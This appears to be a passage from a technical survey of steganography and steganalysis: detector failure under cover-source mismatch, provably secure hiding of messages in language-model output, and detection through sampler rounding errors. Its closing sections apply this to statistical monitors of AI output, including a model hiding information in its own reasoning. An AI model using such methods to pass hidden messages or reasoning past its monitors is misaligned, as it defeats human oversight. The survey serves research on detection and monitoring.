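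SRNet needed only about 100 training pairs to detect StegGNN's images reliably, whereas Tang and colleagues' retrained detector still misclassified about a quarter of images after training on 150,000 pairs. The main reason is probably StegGNN's large payload. It hides a full colour picture in another of the same size, nominally 24 bits per pixel, although the recipient recovers only an approximation. With that much hidden data, a monitor can quickly train a reliable detector from even a small sample of the output.

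## Detectors on unfamiliar cover sources, 2011 to 2026

Of the 1,000 test pictures in the BOSS contest, 153 came from a camera that had taken none of the training pictures. On those 153, the winning detector flagged about 47% of the covers and missed about 8% of the stego images. If half of the 153 were covers, it made roughly 42 mistakes on them (27.5%) and 155 on the other 847 pictures (18%). The 27.5% average understates the problem for a monitor, who would have received false alarms on nearly half of the innocent pictures from that camera.

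A detector learns from its training pictures how irregular neighbouring pixels normally are, and it tends to treat any extra irregularity as a sign of embedding. A noisier sensor or sharpening software can produce the same irregularity without a hidden message. Scores then rise for both covers and stego images from that source while the threshold stays the same, so the detector can mistake covers for stego images. Scores can fall for pictures from a less noisy source, and the detector then misses messages.

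If the scores of covers and stego images follow bell curves of equal width, the BOSS figures imply that the best threshold for the new camera would have given an error of about 23%. By this rough estimate, about half of the extra error came from a misplaced threshold. The rest came from greater overlap between the two groups of scores, which changing the threshold can't fix.

The camera may not have been the only cause. In *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis* (2022), Giboulot, Bas and colleagues point out that the odd pictures had also been JPEG-compressed twice, whereas the others had been compressed only once.

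### Cameras, settings and software

A photograph passes through many steps before anyone hides data in it. Most sensors record only one colour per pixel, and software fills in the other two, a step called demosaicking. The camera or its owner may then remove noise, sharpen the picture, adjust its colours and compress it. *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation*, from 2022, cites studies linking most of these steps to cover-source mismatch and examines another cause, the choice of JPEG software. Chaumont adds differences in image size and resolution to these causes.

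Ordinary editing changes the noise considerably. Suppose the noise in each pixel of a raw photograph is independent of its neighbours and has a variance of 1. A common smoothing filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, with weights of 1/4 for the pixel itself, 1/8 for the four pixels that share its sides, and 1/16 for the corners. This lowers the variance to 0.14 and gives side-by-side pixels a correlation of 0.67. A sharpening filter with a weight of 2 at the centre and −1/4 on each side raises the variance to 4.25 and makes the correlation −0.24. The smoothed and sharpened copies therefore differ thirtyfold in noise variance, though neither contains a message.

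*Steganalysis into the Wild* (Giboulot, Cogranne and Bas, 2018) found that the processing software and the JPEG quantization table, which holds the step size for each coefficient, could make detection much easier or harder. The sensor model and the ISO setting, which controls how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's signal, had only minor effects.

These results came from detectors that used hand-designed features. Neural networks later did well on the varied pictures of the ALASKA contests, which suggested that they might have solved the problem. Giboulot and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison with an EfficientNet, a pretrained network that was among the best in the second contest. They built sets of images, each with 10,000 covers and 10,000 J-UNIWARD stego images at a payload of 0.3 bits per coefficient, then trained detectors on one set and tested them on another.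 The table gives one of the largest increases in error for each cause. Its last column gives results for a detector trained on an equal mixture of the sources in the experiment.

| What differs | Training pictures | Test pictures | Matched training | Mismatched training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Nikon D610, ISO 100 | HTC One A9 phone, ISO 93 | 10.5% | 36.9% | 13.4% |
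| ISO setting | Leica M9, ISO 640 | Leica M9, ISO 160 | 10.5% | 20.2% | 12.8% |
| Processing | Canon EOS 500D, strong noise removal | Canon EOS 500D, minimal processing | 1.5% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Content | Sony Alpha 7, smooth scenes | Sony Alpha 7, textured scenes | 3.4% | 15.9% | not tested |

Changes in processing raised detection error the most, as in 2018. The largest increase the paper reports, 49 percentage points, comes from failed training on heavily sharpened pictures, which left the network performing at chance on every test set. The 48.5-point increase in the table is sounder, because that detector had an error rate of only 0.1% on the strongly denoised pictures it had trained on. With the low-noise Nikon, changes in processing added at most 21 points.

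The camera mattered more than the 2018 study suggested. The Nikon and the HTC phone had almost the same ISO setting, and their pictures went through the same software, yet training the detector on the wrong camera more than tripled its error. The two cameras probably also photographed different scenes, which would explain part of the increase. Changing only the content had a smaller effect, even though the experiment compared extremes.

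The error from mismatch also depends on which camera supplies the training pictures. A detector trained on iPad pictures had an error of only 5.1% on pictures from the Nikon, but one trained on the Nikon pictures had an error of 33.9% on the iPad pictures. The Nikon has a large, high-quality sensor, and its nearly noiseless pictures are easy to classify, but they make a poor training set because they contain few examples of noise that doesn't come from a hidden message.

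These error rates are lower than a detector would have in real use, because Giboulot and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test set afterwards. A monitor facing an unknown source would keep its old threshold and make additional errors of the kind seen in BOSS.

### Mixing sources or choosing among them

*Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) lists three early remedies. In the first, which researchers call holistic, the monitor trains one detector on a mixture of sources. In the other two, called atomistic, he trains a separate detector for each source and uses the one closest to the suspect pictures, choosing it either once for the whole set or separately for each picture.

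Training on mixtures of sources used to require huge amounts of data. In *Steganalysis with cover-source mismatch and a small learning database*, Pasquet, Bringay and Chaumont (2014) reduced that requirement with an ensemble of simple classifiers that discarded unhelpful features after training. They assumed that the monitor knows the hiding method and the payload but not the source of the pictures. Their detector did 2.3% better than the previous best method with a training set a hundred times smaller. They also tried to improve the results further by sorting pictures into clusters, an approach they called islets.

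Neural networks made mixing more effective. In the 2022 experiments, the mixed training set was no larger than any of the others, yet the error was never more than 6 points above that of matched training. Rich models had needed many more pictures in the mixture to do as well. But every source in the 2022 tests was also in the mixture, so the experiments show only that one network can handle several known sources, which is easier than handling a source absent from its training set.

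A more varied mixture of sources is not always better. *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (2022) found that some combinations work badly, and that a small, carefully chosen one can do better on pictures from the internet. Its method picks a few sources that together represent a large pool.

One way to identify the closest source is to train a second classifier that assigns each suspect picture to one of the available sources. Another, from *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (2023), compares whole sets of pictures. It finds the main directions in which the features vary within each set, then selects the training source whose directions are closest to those of the suspect pictures, as measured by the chordal distance. Both approaches fail if none of the available sources is suitable, and even a small difference in JPEG quality can spoil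 an otherwise good match.

A monitor who can't find a suitable source might still detect the mismatch and refuse to give a verdict, which Chaumont suggests may be the ultimate solution. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies* describes such a check for a set of pictures from one suspect. The check compares the verdicts of two classifiers, the second trained on the same pictures as the first but with a further random message embedded in each, and treats contradictions as a warning that neither is reliable. Refusing to give a verdict avoids false accusations, but it leaves the monitor with no evidence about the pictures he most needs to judge.

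### Building a training set for the suspect

Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, propose making the missing source instead of looking for it. Their system, TADA (Target Alignment through Data Adaptation), learns to imitate the unknown processing from a few hundred of the suspect's pictures. It works as follows:

1. The monitor takes raw photographs from the ALASKA collection, demosaics them, and passes them through a filter with adjustable weights. He then compresses them with the quantization table that he reads from the suspect's files.
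2. A second, fixed filter removes most of the content from both sets of pictures and leaves the noise.
3. The program compares the variance of the noise, the way it varies together at different positions, and the distribution of its values. It adjusts the weights to reduce the differences, with a penalty for unrealistic pictures.
4. Once the weights settle, the monitor processes a larger set of raw photographs in the same way, hides messages in copies of them, and trains an ordinary detector on the pairs.

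Matching correlations alone would not be enough in the third step, because correlations don't measure the overall strength of the noise. Doubling all the noise leaves them unchanged but makes a detector more likely to flag each picture.

Some or all of the suspect's pictures may contain messages, which would distort the noise that TADA is designed to imitate. TADA therefore uses the hider's embedding costs to find places he has probably left unchanged. It keeps only patches where the chance of a change is below 1%, and discards the smoothest ones because they reveal little about the processing. Without this selection, TADA did not reliably find the right processing when half or all of the pictures contained messages.

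The monitor must know the hiding method and the payload. He also needs several hundred pictures that went through the same processing and share a quantization table, and he can check the table by reading the files. He does not need to know how the suspect processed his pictures or which of them carry messages.

Abecidan and colleagues first tested TADA on artificial targets made with the smoothing and sharpening filters from the calculation above. Every target picture contained a message. For the smoothing filter, TADA learned a centre weight of 0.41, with 0.105 on each side and 0.042 at the corners, while the true weights were 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. A detector trained on pictures made without the filter had an error 50 points higher than one trained on matched pictures. TADA's weights were accurate enough to reduce this gap to 2 points. For the sharpening filter, TADA reduced the gap from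 27 points to zero.

The harder test used pictures from three Flickr users, each of whom had posted thousands of photographs from a single camera. Only the users knew how they had edited them. TADA used 500 unlabelled pictures from each user to learn a 5 by 5 filter and the weights for converting colour to grey. All methods then trained a simple classifier on DCTR features from 1,000 pairs of cover and stego images, with UERD at 1 bpnzAC as the hiding method. With matched training, the errors were 1% for the Sony and Canon users and 3% for the Nikon user. The table shows how many percentage points each of the other training sets added to these errors.

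| Training set | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No processing imitated, correct quantization table | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| Mixture of eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Closest of the eight for each user | 27 | 17 | 48 |
| Closest of the eight for each picture | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| TADA, suspect's pictures all covers | 7 | 9 | 27 |
| TADA, half covers and half stego | 8 | 7 | 26 |
| TADA, all stego | 9 | 6 | 24 |

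TADA was the most consistent method, though not always the best, and its performance hardly depended on how many of the suspect's pictures contained messages. Choosing a source for each picture matched the Nikon user perfectly, presumably because one of the eight sources resembled that user's processing. For the Canon user, choosing a single source by chordal distance was worse than imitating no processing.

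Even with TADA, the detector's total error on the Canon pictures was 25% to 28%, at more than twice the usual test payload. Abecidan and colleagues note that their simple filter can't reproduce resizing or strongly non-linear editing. Using a single demosaicking method may be another limit. They cite earlier research that demosaicking is not the main cause of mismatch, but in the 2022 experiments on iPad pictures, changing the demosaicking method within the same minimal software raised the error from 2.7% to 40%.

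Three users are also too few to show how often the method would work. The researchers excluded resized pictures, so the test covered only pictures posted at their original size. Resizing is common online, so the average suspect might be harder to imitate than these three.

### Unseen collections and unseen hiding methods

A monitor may face an unfamiliar hiding method as well as an unfamiliar source. Chaumont uses the term stego-mismatch for an unfamiliar method or a wrong guess about the payload. Several groups tested detectors on unfamiliar methods, unfamiliar sources or both in 2026, mostly with neural networks that hide a large payload in a picture and are easy to detect under matched conditions.

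Sun and colleagues trained detectors on pictures from ALASKA#2 and tested them on DIV2K, a collection of high-quality photographs, using the same hiding method. They reported the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of stego images caught. Against DS, one of the earliest networks for hiding pictures in pictures, the F1 scores of four detectors fell from 0.97–0.99 to 0.01–0.03. With equal numbers of covers and stego images, an F1 of 0.02 means that a detector catches at most 2% of the stego images. The BOSS winner had raised too many alarms on its unfamiliar camera, but these detectors raised so few correct ones that a monitor would probably conclude that nobody was hiding anything.

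The direction of the change mattered too. Detectors trained on DIV2K and tested on ALASKA#2 failed against HiNet, another picture-hiding network. The rich model's F1 score fell to 0.02, and the scores of three neural networks fell to between 0.17 and 0.24. Most detectors still easily caught two other hiding methods, PRIS and CRoSS, in both directions. The traces these methods leave seem to depend less on the cover.

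Changing the hiding method often reduced accuracy just as much. StegNet, one of the strongest detectors in the benchmark, was trained on StegFormer and had an F1 of 0.98 on that method, but 0.01 on DS and CRoSS and 0.06 on DeepMIH. But Xu-Net trained on CRoSS scored between 0.86 and 0.88 on three other methods. Detectors trained on hidden pictures and tested on hidden text, or the reverse, had an average F1 between 0.10 and 0.30.

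In *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues trained six standard detectors on photographs of faces with messages hidden by one network, then tested them on general photographs from ImageNet with messages hidden by other networks. SRNet classified 89% of pictures correctly for one hiding method but 50% to 55% in the six other tests. Guessing would give 50%. Xu-Net beat guessing in only one test.

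Wang and colleagues' own detector classified 77% to 87% of pictures correctly. It runs a hiding network in reverse to extract whatever the picture contains. The network is trained to return the secret from a stego image but to return a cover unchanged. If the output closely resembles the input, the detector classifies the picture as a cover. To prepare the network for weaker hiding methods, Wang and colleagues weakened the hidden signal by a random amount in each training picture. Without this step, the detector did no better than guessing against two of the hiding methods.

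The comparison somewhat favours the new detector, because it trained for 50 passes through the data and the standard detectors trained for 10. Even so, SRNet did slightly better than the new detector in the one test where SRNet worked. The new detector relies on a trait of networks that hide whole pictures, so it offers no obvious help against J-UNIWARD or a short hidden text.

Video detectors have similar trouble. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A H.265/HEVC Video Steganalysis Algorithm Based on CU Block Structure Gradients*, studied programs that hide data by changing how a video compressor divides each frame into blocks. Three existing detectors that examine other parts of the compressed file scored between 48.5% and 53.5%, about the same as guessing. Zhang and colleagues then gave several networks the right features, but trained them on high-resolution videos and tested them on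 smaller ones with two unseen hiding methods. The competing networks became noticeably less accurate and stable. The evidence from this second test is thin because the smaller videos came from only five original sequences.

### How mismatch affects the hider

Abecidan and colleagues remark that hiders can exploit mismatch, because a detector that has become less sensitive lets larger payloads through. To do this deliberately, a hider has to know or guess which sources the monitor trained on, and a wrong guess may make his pictures look more suspicious. The BOSS winner flagged 92% of the stego images from the unfamiliar camera, but it also flagged so many covers that a flag only doubled the odds of a hidden message, so the hider could have blended in with the camera's other owners.

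The same uncertainty affects a hider who relies on his own detector, as Dworetzky and Fridrich's sender did. The Backpack experiments do not show how well training against a detector works when the cover source changes, because hider and monitor both used BOSSbase. A hider who uses hand-designed embedding costs, such as J-UNIWARD's, is less affected because he computes them from the cover and does not have to guess the monitor's training data.

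Neural hiding programs also keep working on unfamiliar covers. When Sun and colleagues moved DeepMIH between ALASKA#2 and DIV2K, the stego images still looked almost identical to the covers, and the recipient recovered the secret picture almost as well. Methods that hide text lose more accuracy. The best one returned 98% of messages without an error when it had trained on ALASKA#2, but 86% when it had trained on DIV2K. Sun and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer much better than detectors do. However, they measured how well attacks transfer by picture quality and message recovery, neither of which shows that the pictures would be hard to detect.

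The hider's greatest advantage may be that he, not the monitor, chooses the source. Messages in some sources are hard to detect even for a monitor who has trained on pictures from the same source. In the 2022 experiments, a detector trained this way had an error of 0.1% on strongly denoised pictures from the Canon EOS 500D at ISO 1600, but 36% on moderately sharpened ones from the same camera. A hider can therefore gain more from a noisy setting and a sharpening filter than from a better hiding method.

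### Ready for real use?

In a 2013 position paper, Ker, Fridrich, Bas, Pevný and several colleagues judged that laboratory detectors were not ready for real use. They included their own published results in this criticism.

Part of that judgement is out of date. A monitor who can collect pictures from the relevant sources can now train one network on all of them and lose only a few percentage points. The winners of the first ALASKA contest also handled widely varied processing well, though they had the program that did the processing.

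The judgement still held in 2026 for sources that the monitor can neither sample nor reproduce. In the Flickr experiment, the monitor knew the hiding method and the exact payload and had 500 pictures from the suspect, yet TADA's total error was 8% to 10% for the Sony user. If those errors were evenly split between misses and false alarms, and one picture in ten thousand carried a message, only about one in a thousand flagged pictures would contain a message. TADA is better suited to an investigator who already suspects one person than to a monitor who screens everyone's pictures.

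The monitor also cannot rely on pooling many pictures from one sender. Pooling averages out random errors, but an unfamiliar camera shifts all of the sender's scores in the same direction, so more pictures can make the monitor more confident in a wrong answer. The BOSS error rates imply that the unfamiliar camera raised the scores of its covers by about 0.8 standard deviations, assuming that the detector made both kinds of error equally often on the familiar cameras. After 100 pictures, the average score of an innocent owner of that camera would be about 8 standard errors above the average for covers from familiar cameras.

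## Hiding in the output of generative models, 2019 to 2026

Anyone who runs a language model can compute the exact distribution of its output, which nobody can do for a camera's photographs. The model gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Ordinary software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A hider with the model therefore has the exact knowledge of the cover source that perfect hiding requires, as long as whoever watches the channel accepts the model's output as an ordinary cover.

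*When Provably Secure Steganography Meets Generative Models* (2018) made this point early and tested the idea on image and speech generators. Since 2019, most of this research has used text, because language models output their probabilities directly.

### Random numbers that carry a message

Suppose a model has written "The morning was" and only four tokens can come next. The software draws a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains u.

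| Token | Probability | Chosen if u lies between | Information in bits | Probability with a Huffman code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 0.4 | 0 and 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.5 |
| mild | 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.7 | 1.74 | 0.25 |
| wet | 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 2.32 | 0.125 |
| foggy | 0.1 | 0.9 and 1 | 3.32 | 0.125 |

The hider replaces u with a number whose binary digits are the bits of an encrypted message. Good encryption makes those bits look like coin tosses, so each token still appears with the probability the model gives it. A recipient with the same key, model and preceding text can work out the same intervals and learn from each token which interval contained the number.

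In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, Pang and Bai (2026) prove that such a method is secure. They first replace the program's random numbers, which come from a generator controlled by the key, with truly random ones. A monitor who noticed the replacement could distinguish the generator's output from true randomness, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. With truly random numbers, the message has no effect on how often any token appears, so the program behaves exactly like ordinary sampling. The monitor may know the model, the prompt and the hiding program, but not the key.

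Pooling many texts doesn't help the warden, and the square root law doesn't limit the payload, because the texts contain no statistical trace that could accumulate.

A method that preserves the distribution still can't carry more bits per token, on average, than the entropy. A token with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, and the entropy is the average of this quantity weighted by probability, which is 1.85 bits in the example. If one token were nearly certain, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be only 0.24 bits.

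Models that follow instructions often assign nearly all the probability to one next token. In Pang and Bai's experiments, ordinary output had an average entropy of 0.62 bits per token for Llama 3, 0.82 for Mistral and 1.56 for Qwen2. At that rate, Llama 3 would have to write about 170,000 tokens, more than a typical novel, to hide the 13 kilobytes that can be hidden in one greyscale photograph at 0.4 bits per pixel.

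The last column of the table shows why an older kind of method, Huffman coding, can be detected. A Huffman code assigns short strings of bits to likely tokens and longer ones to unlikely tokens. Random message bits then select tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, even where the model's probabilities are different. In the example, the KL divergence is about 0.037 per token, and after 100 such tokens a monitor who knows the model could reach a P_E of about 0.09. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), a paper by the same two researchers on another method, lists Huffman coding and several grouping methods among those that often alter the model's distribution.

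### From arithmetic coding to list decoding

Most of these methods build on arithmetic coding, a compression technique that represents a whole text as a small interval between 0 and 1. The hider runs it in reverse, using the model's probabilities to decompress the secret bits into text (*OD-Stega*, 2024). If the first token is "mild", the number represented by the secret bits lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The program stretches this interval to run from 0 to 1 and uses the number's new position to choose the next token, which wastes almost no information. However, Fleshman (2026), in *STEALTH*, does not count the method as provably secure, because it reuses randomness from one token to the next.

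*Meteor* (Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, 2021) introduced a scheme of the same name that encrypts the message bits afresh for every token. This made a security proof possible, but the recipient can now keep only the leading bits that a token determines. In the example, "calm" shows that the first bit is 0, "wet" that it is 1, and "foggy" that the first three bits are 111. "Mild" determines no bits, because its interval extends to both sides of one half. The average is 0.9 bits per token, about half the entropy.

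Discop (2023) uses rotated copies of the row of intervals. Sender and recipient draw the same random number from their key, and the message determines which copy the sender uses to look up the token. If the copies give different tokens, the recipient can tell which copy the sender used. But likely tokens occupy much of every copy, so the copies often agree. According to Pang and Bai, this limits the payload to about the information in the most likely token, which is 1.32 bits in the example and 0.04 bits in the nearly certain case. A variant that arranges the tokens in a Huffman tree carries more, without the distortion described above, but it must build a new tree for every token.

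The third approach, iMEC (2023), treats hiding as a minimum-entropy coupling problem. A coupling is a joint distribution of two quantities, here the encrypted message and the next token, that leaves the distribution of each unchanged. The hider wants the coupling with the lowest joint entropy, because the token then reveals as much as possible about the message to someone who has the key. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *Shifting-Merging* that the algorithm may miss the best coupling at individual steps and that the recipient doesn't always recover the right message.

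Their own method shifts the intervals by a random amount that both sides know, then carries partial information from one token to the next. Shimmer works the same way. *SparSamp* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also lets evidence build up over several tokens, and it is fast. Wang and colleagues report up to 755 hidden bits per second with the language model GPT-2 and 9,223 with a speech generator.

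Pang and Bai's 2026 method keeps a list of up to about a million candidate messages. For each token, the sender makes a separate random draw for every candidate and sends the token drawn for the true message. The recipient repeats the draws and removes every candidate whose draw gave a different token. When the list becomes short, both sides extend the remaining candidates by another bit. At the end, a 20-bit check identifies the true message.

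The table gives the share of the text's information that each method turned into message bits in Pang and Bai's tests.

| Method | Year | Mistral | Qwen2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 2021 | 63% | 59% | 54% |
| Discop | 2023 | 40% | 44% | 48% |
| Discop with Huffman tree | 2023 | 80% | 85% | 77% |
| Shimmer | 2025 | 78% | 84% | 72% |
| SparSamp | 2025 | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| List decoding | 2026 | 98% | 99% | 99% |

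After five years of work, methods thus use nearly all the available capacity. A hider who wants to send more per token must choose a less predictable model or give up some security. *OD-Stega* (Huang et al., 2026) gives up some security by altering the probabilities to gain capacity, while keeping the divergence within a set limit. Such a limit protects short messages better than long ones. If each token added 0.001 to the divergence, P_E would be at least 0.45 after 20 tokens, but that guarantee would no longer hold after 2,000.

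### What trained detectors find

Pang and Bai trained a separate neural text detector for each steganographic method, using 1,000 texts with hidden messages and 1,000 ordinary samples from the same model. The detectors' F1 scores were between 50% and 55% for all eight provably secure methods in the comparison, about what guessing would give.

The highest score, 55.3%, was for Group, a method that Liao, Yang and colleagues derived from a general framework in *A Framework for Designing Provably Secure Steganography*. The difference is within the variation between training runs. But Group's texts were also less predictable than ordinary samples on all three models, which a distribution-preserving method should not cause. This could be chance or a flaw in the implementation, which a proof of the mathematical method does not cover.

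Fleshman compared STEALTH, which preserves the distribution, with a version of arithmetic coding that deliberately rounds the model's probabilities to 12 binary digits. Both methods hid messages in comments that three models wrote on news articles. Of the four detectors that were given only the text, RoBERTa was the best at spotting the rounded version. Three simpler classifiers were given only statistics of each comment, mostly computed from the model's probabilities, such as how likely each token had been.

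| Detector | AUC on STEALTH | AUC on 12-bit arithmetic coding |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, text only | 0.498 to 0.507 | 0.515 to 0.585 |
| Classifiers that use the model's probabilities | 0.48 to 0.52 | up to 0.67 |

Even against the crude method, single comments gave these detectors little evidence. RoBERTa had only 200 texts of each kind for that test, against 2,000 for STEALTH, so more training data might well have raised its score. A weak detector is also enough when the monitor can pool its scores over many comments from the same sender. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.67 corresponds to a P_E of about 0.38 for one comment and 0.06 for 25. Pooling would not help the monitor against STEALTH.

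Having the model therefore helps a monitor only if the hider has distorted its distribution.

### Rounding errors in the sampler

The proofs assume exact probabilities, but computers round them. A program that works with 12 binary digits divides the range from 0 to 1 into 4,096 slots. A token with a probability of one in a million should get far less than one slot. The token never appears if the program rounds its share down to zero, and it appears about 244 times as often as it should if the program rounds up to a full slot.

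Cao, Wang and Hu turned this into a detection method in *Breaking the "Provable Security"* (2026). According to Fleshman, who repeated their test, it counts the tokens that had an extremely low probability under the model and compares the count with the number expected from ordinary sampling. A shortage of such tokens suggests that a program with limited precision chose the text's tokens.

On Fleshman's texts, the test easily detected 12-bit arithmetic coding. The count of tokens with a probability below 2⁻²⁴ (about one in 17 million) was 56 standard deviations above the expected value, apparently because this program rounded up. A 16-bit version stood out only among tokens with a probability below 2⁻³², and a 32-bit version was borderline, at about two standard deviations. STEALTH passed at every threshold.

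The test needs a lot of text because tokens with probabilities below 2⁻²⁴ are rare. Honest sampling should have produced about 74 of them in roughly 880,000 tokens. At that rate, even a program that never produced any would fall three standard deviations short of the expected count only after about 107,000 tokens.

The default sampler in Hugging Face, a widely used software library, hides no messages, but its count of rare tokens was 6.4 standard deviations too low at the same threshold. The shortfall arises because the sampler adds up the probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic. A monitor who compared texts with the model's exact probabilities would therefore accuse ordinary users. By Fleshman's figures, the library produced roughly 19 of these rare tokens and STEALTH about 60, which is close to the correct number. If nearly everyone used the library's sampler, a hider with a perfect sampler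 would stand out, and so would an innocent user of a more accurate one.

So the cover source is the model together with the software that runs it. More precise arithmetic removes the traces of rounding, and a hider who knows which software innocent users run can in principle also copy its rounding errors.

Image generators have a similar weakness. Many of them start from a long list of random numbers, and the hider chooses those numbers to carry the message. *Rethinking Security of Diffusion-based Generative Steganography* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods resist traditional detectors, which examine the finished picture. *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (Levecque, Noirault and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the starting numbers, in particular the length of the vector they form. With 16,384 numbers, the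 squared length normally varies by about 1.1% from picture to picture. A hiding method that changed it by 1% would be hard to detect from one picture, but detectable from a few dozen. The paper also offers the hider a fix.

### Sender and recipient on different computers

Rounding also makes it hard for the recipient to reproduce the sender's probabilities, which have to match exactly. Two computers rarely get the same result to the last digit, because the result of a long sum depends on the order in which a graphics card adds the terms. That order differs between cards and even between two ways of running the same model on one card.

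Fleshman measured the consequences for arithmetic coding and Discop. When the recipient repeated the sender's computation step by step on the same kind of card, he recovered every message. On a different card he recovered none, although the probabilities differed by only about 1% per token. When he instead read the finished text in a single pass on the sender's own card, he recovered no messages with arithmetic coding and at most 1.5% with Discop. One wrong interval corrupts everything decoded after it, and in the single-pass test with arithmetic coding, the recipient decoded five to seven bits correctly before this happened.

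Bauer and colleagues' remedy is for both sides to compute in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes the differences too small to matter. It worked in Fleshman's tests once several operations that silently fell back to 32 bits were corrected. But hardly anyone runs language models this way. A monitor with both a 64-bit and an ordinary copy of the model can check which fits a sender's comments better, and the difference becomes clear over many comments.

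STEALTH assumes that the sender and recipient will compute slightly different probabilities. For each possible token, the sender draws a random number from the key and divides it by the token's probability, then chooses the token with the smallest result. These choices follow the model's distribution exactly, and a slight difference in probability changes the choice only when the smallest results are nearly equal. The recipient treats those changes as transmission errors and removes them with an error-correcting code.

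About 1% of tokens changed when the recipient ran the same model differently, and 24% to 37% changed when he used a smaller model of the same family. Given enough text, he still recovered every test message, even with a model from a different company. A monitor can therefore no longer count on differences between the sender's and recipient's setups to disrupt hidden messages. Tolerating these differences reduces capacity, however. For a 256-bit message, STEALTH carried about 0.4 bits per token, whereas arithmetic coding carried nearly 1 under ideal conditions.

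Other methods require less of the sender and recipient. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* needs only a model service that accepts a seed, the number that starts a random number generator, so the sender never has to see the model's probabilities. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) also communicates through seeds. *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (2024) lets the sender and recipient run different models, but Fleshman quotes a payload of at most 0.044 bits per token for it.

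Nearly all these methods still require a secret key agreed on beforehand. STEALTH's users must also agree on the length of the message and a rule for building the prompts. Public-key steganography can replace the shared secret in theory, but the two sides still have to arrange where to look and which model to use.

An active monitor could interfere with hidden messages by changing a few words in every text. After such a change, a recipient who uses one of the exact methods computes all later probabilities from the wrong context. *STEAD* (2026) addresses this with a diffusion language model, a different kind of text generator. Its method withstood random insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens better than the methods it was compared with.

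### One text, several sets of tokens

The proofs also assume that the recipient receives tokens, but he receives text. Jiang (2026), in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, gives the example of a sender whose model produces "week" and then "end". The recipient's software reads "weekend" as a single token, computes different probabilities from then on, and cannot recover the message. Such cases are rare, at most 8 in 1,000 tokens in Jiang's samples, but one is enough to make a message unrecoverable. With models of about 7 billion parameters, between 5% and 10% of 128-bit messages are lost this way, according to earlier work that Jiang cites.

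Early fixes removed one of the conflicting tokens from the model's choices. The receiver could then read the message reliably, but the security proof no longer held, because a monitor who knew the model might notice that "week" never appeared where "weekend" was also possible.

A later method, SyncPool, leaves the model's distribution unchanged. It groups tokens that begin the same way. The message determines the group, and random numbers shared by sender and receiver determine the token within it. But a single space is a token, and most English word tokens begin with a space, so these tokens all fall into one group. With Llama 3.1's full vocabulary, the largest group held 88% of the probability on average, leaving only 14% of the entropy for the message. Methods that track several readings of the text at once keep nearly all the entropy but must run the model more than four times per token.

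Jiang's solution uses the shared key only to decide whether to end a token where a longer one could continue, and the message determines everything else. This lost 7% to 9% of the entropy in English, Chinese and Japanese. Jiang also proves that no method can lose less if it preserves the distribution, never fails, works with every model and runs the model on only one reading of the text. The recipient's program correctly read all 1,800 texts in the main comparison. A careful hider can therefore solve the problem of ambiguous tokens by giving up a little capacity.

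### Is text from a model suspicious in itself?

All these proofs compare texts that carry a message with other texts from the same model. They do not cover how either kind compares with human writing. In Fleshman's example, the hider posts comments under news articles. If readers of the site normally write their own comments, a detector of machine-written text could flag the hider without finding any sign of a hidden message.

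How serious this is depends on the detector and the channel. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* that people and models share many stock phrases, which can overwhelm the signal statistical detectors look for. Where many people use models to write, even a correct flag is weak evidence of steganography. If one machine-written comment in 1,000 carried a hidden message, a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag 999 innocent comments for each one that carried a message.

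No change to the hiding method can fix this, because passing as human would require the exact distribution of human comments, which is as unknown as that of photographs. The hider can only choose a channel where model output is normal, such as messages between software agents, and must also use normal settings. The low entropy of current models gives the hider a reason to make the output more random than usual, but a monitor could notice that, just as it could notice 64-bit arithmetic.

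The monitor needs a reference for what normal output looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that no such reference is available when a model hides information in its own reasoning.

The monitor can also look beyond the text. Pang and Bai stress that their method hides the content of a conversation but not who writes to whom, when or how often. The number of messages can also matter. STEALTH's sender may have to keep posting comments until the recipient has enough text, but Fleshman's proof covers only conversations whose length does not depend on the secret key.

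## Statistical monitors of AI output, 2023 to 2026

Two current uses of statistical monitors on AI output resemble steganalysis. The first is distinguishing machine-written text from human writing. Human text corresponds to the cover, and an evader rewrites machine text until it passes as human. The second is detecting information that a model hides in its own output. Researchers have spent several years measuring how detectors of machine-written text perform against evaders, but most evidence on detecting hidden information comes from codes that researchers planted themselves.

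### How far apart human and machine text are

Limits on text detectors usually rest on the total variation distance (TV). If H(x) is the probability that a person writes the text x and M(x) the probability that a machine does, then

TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

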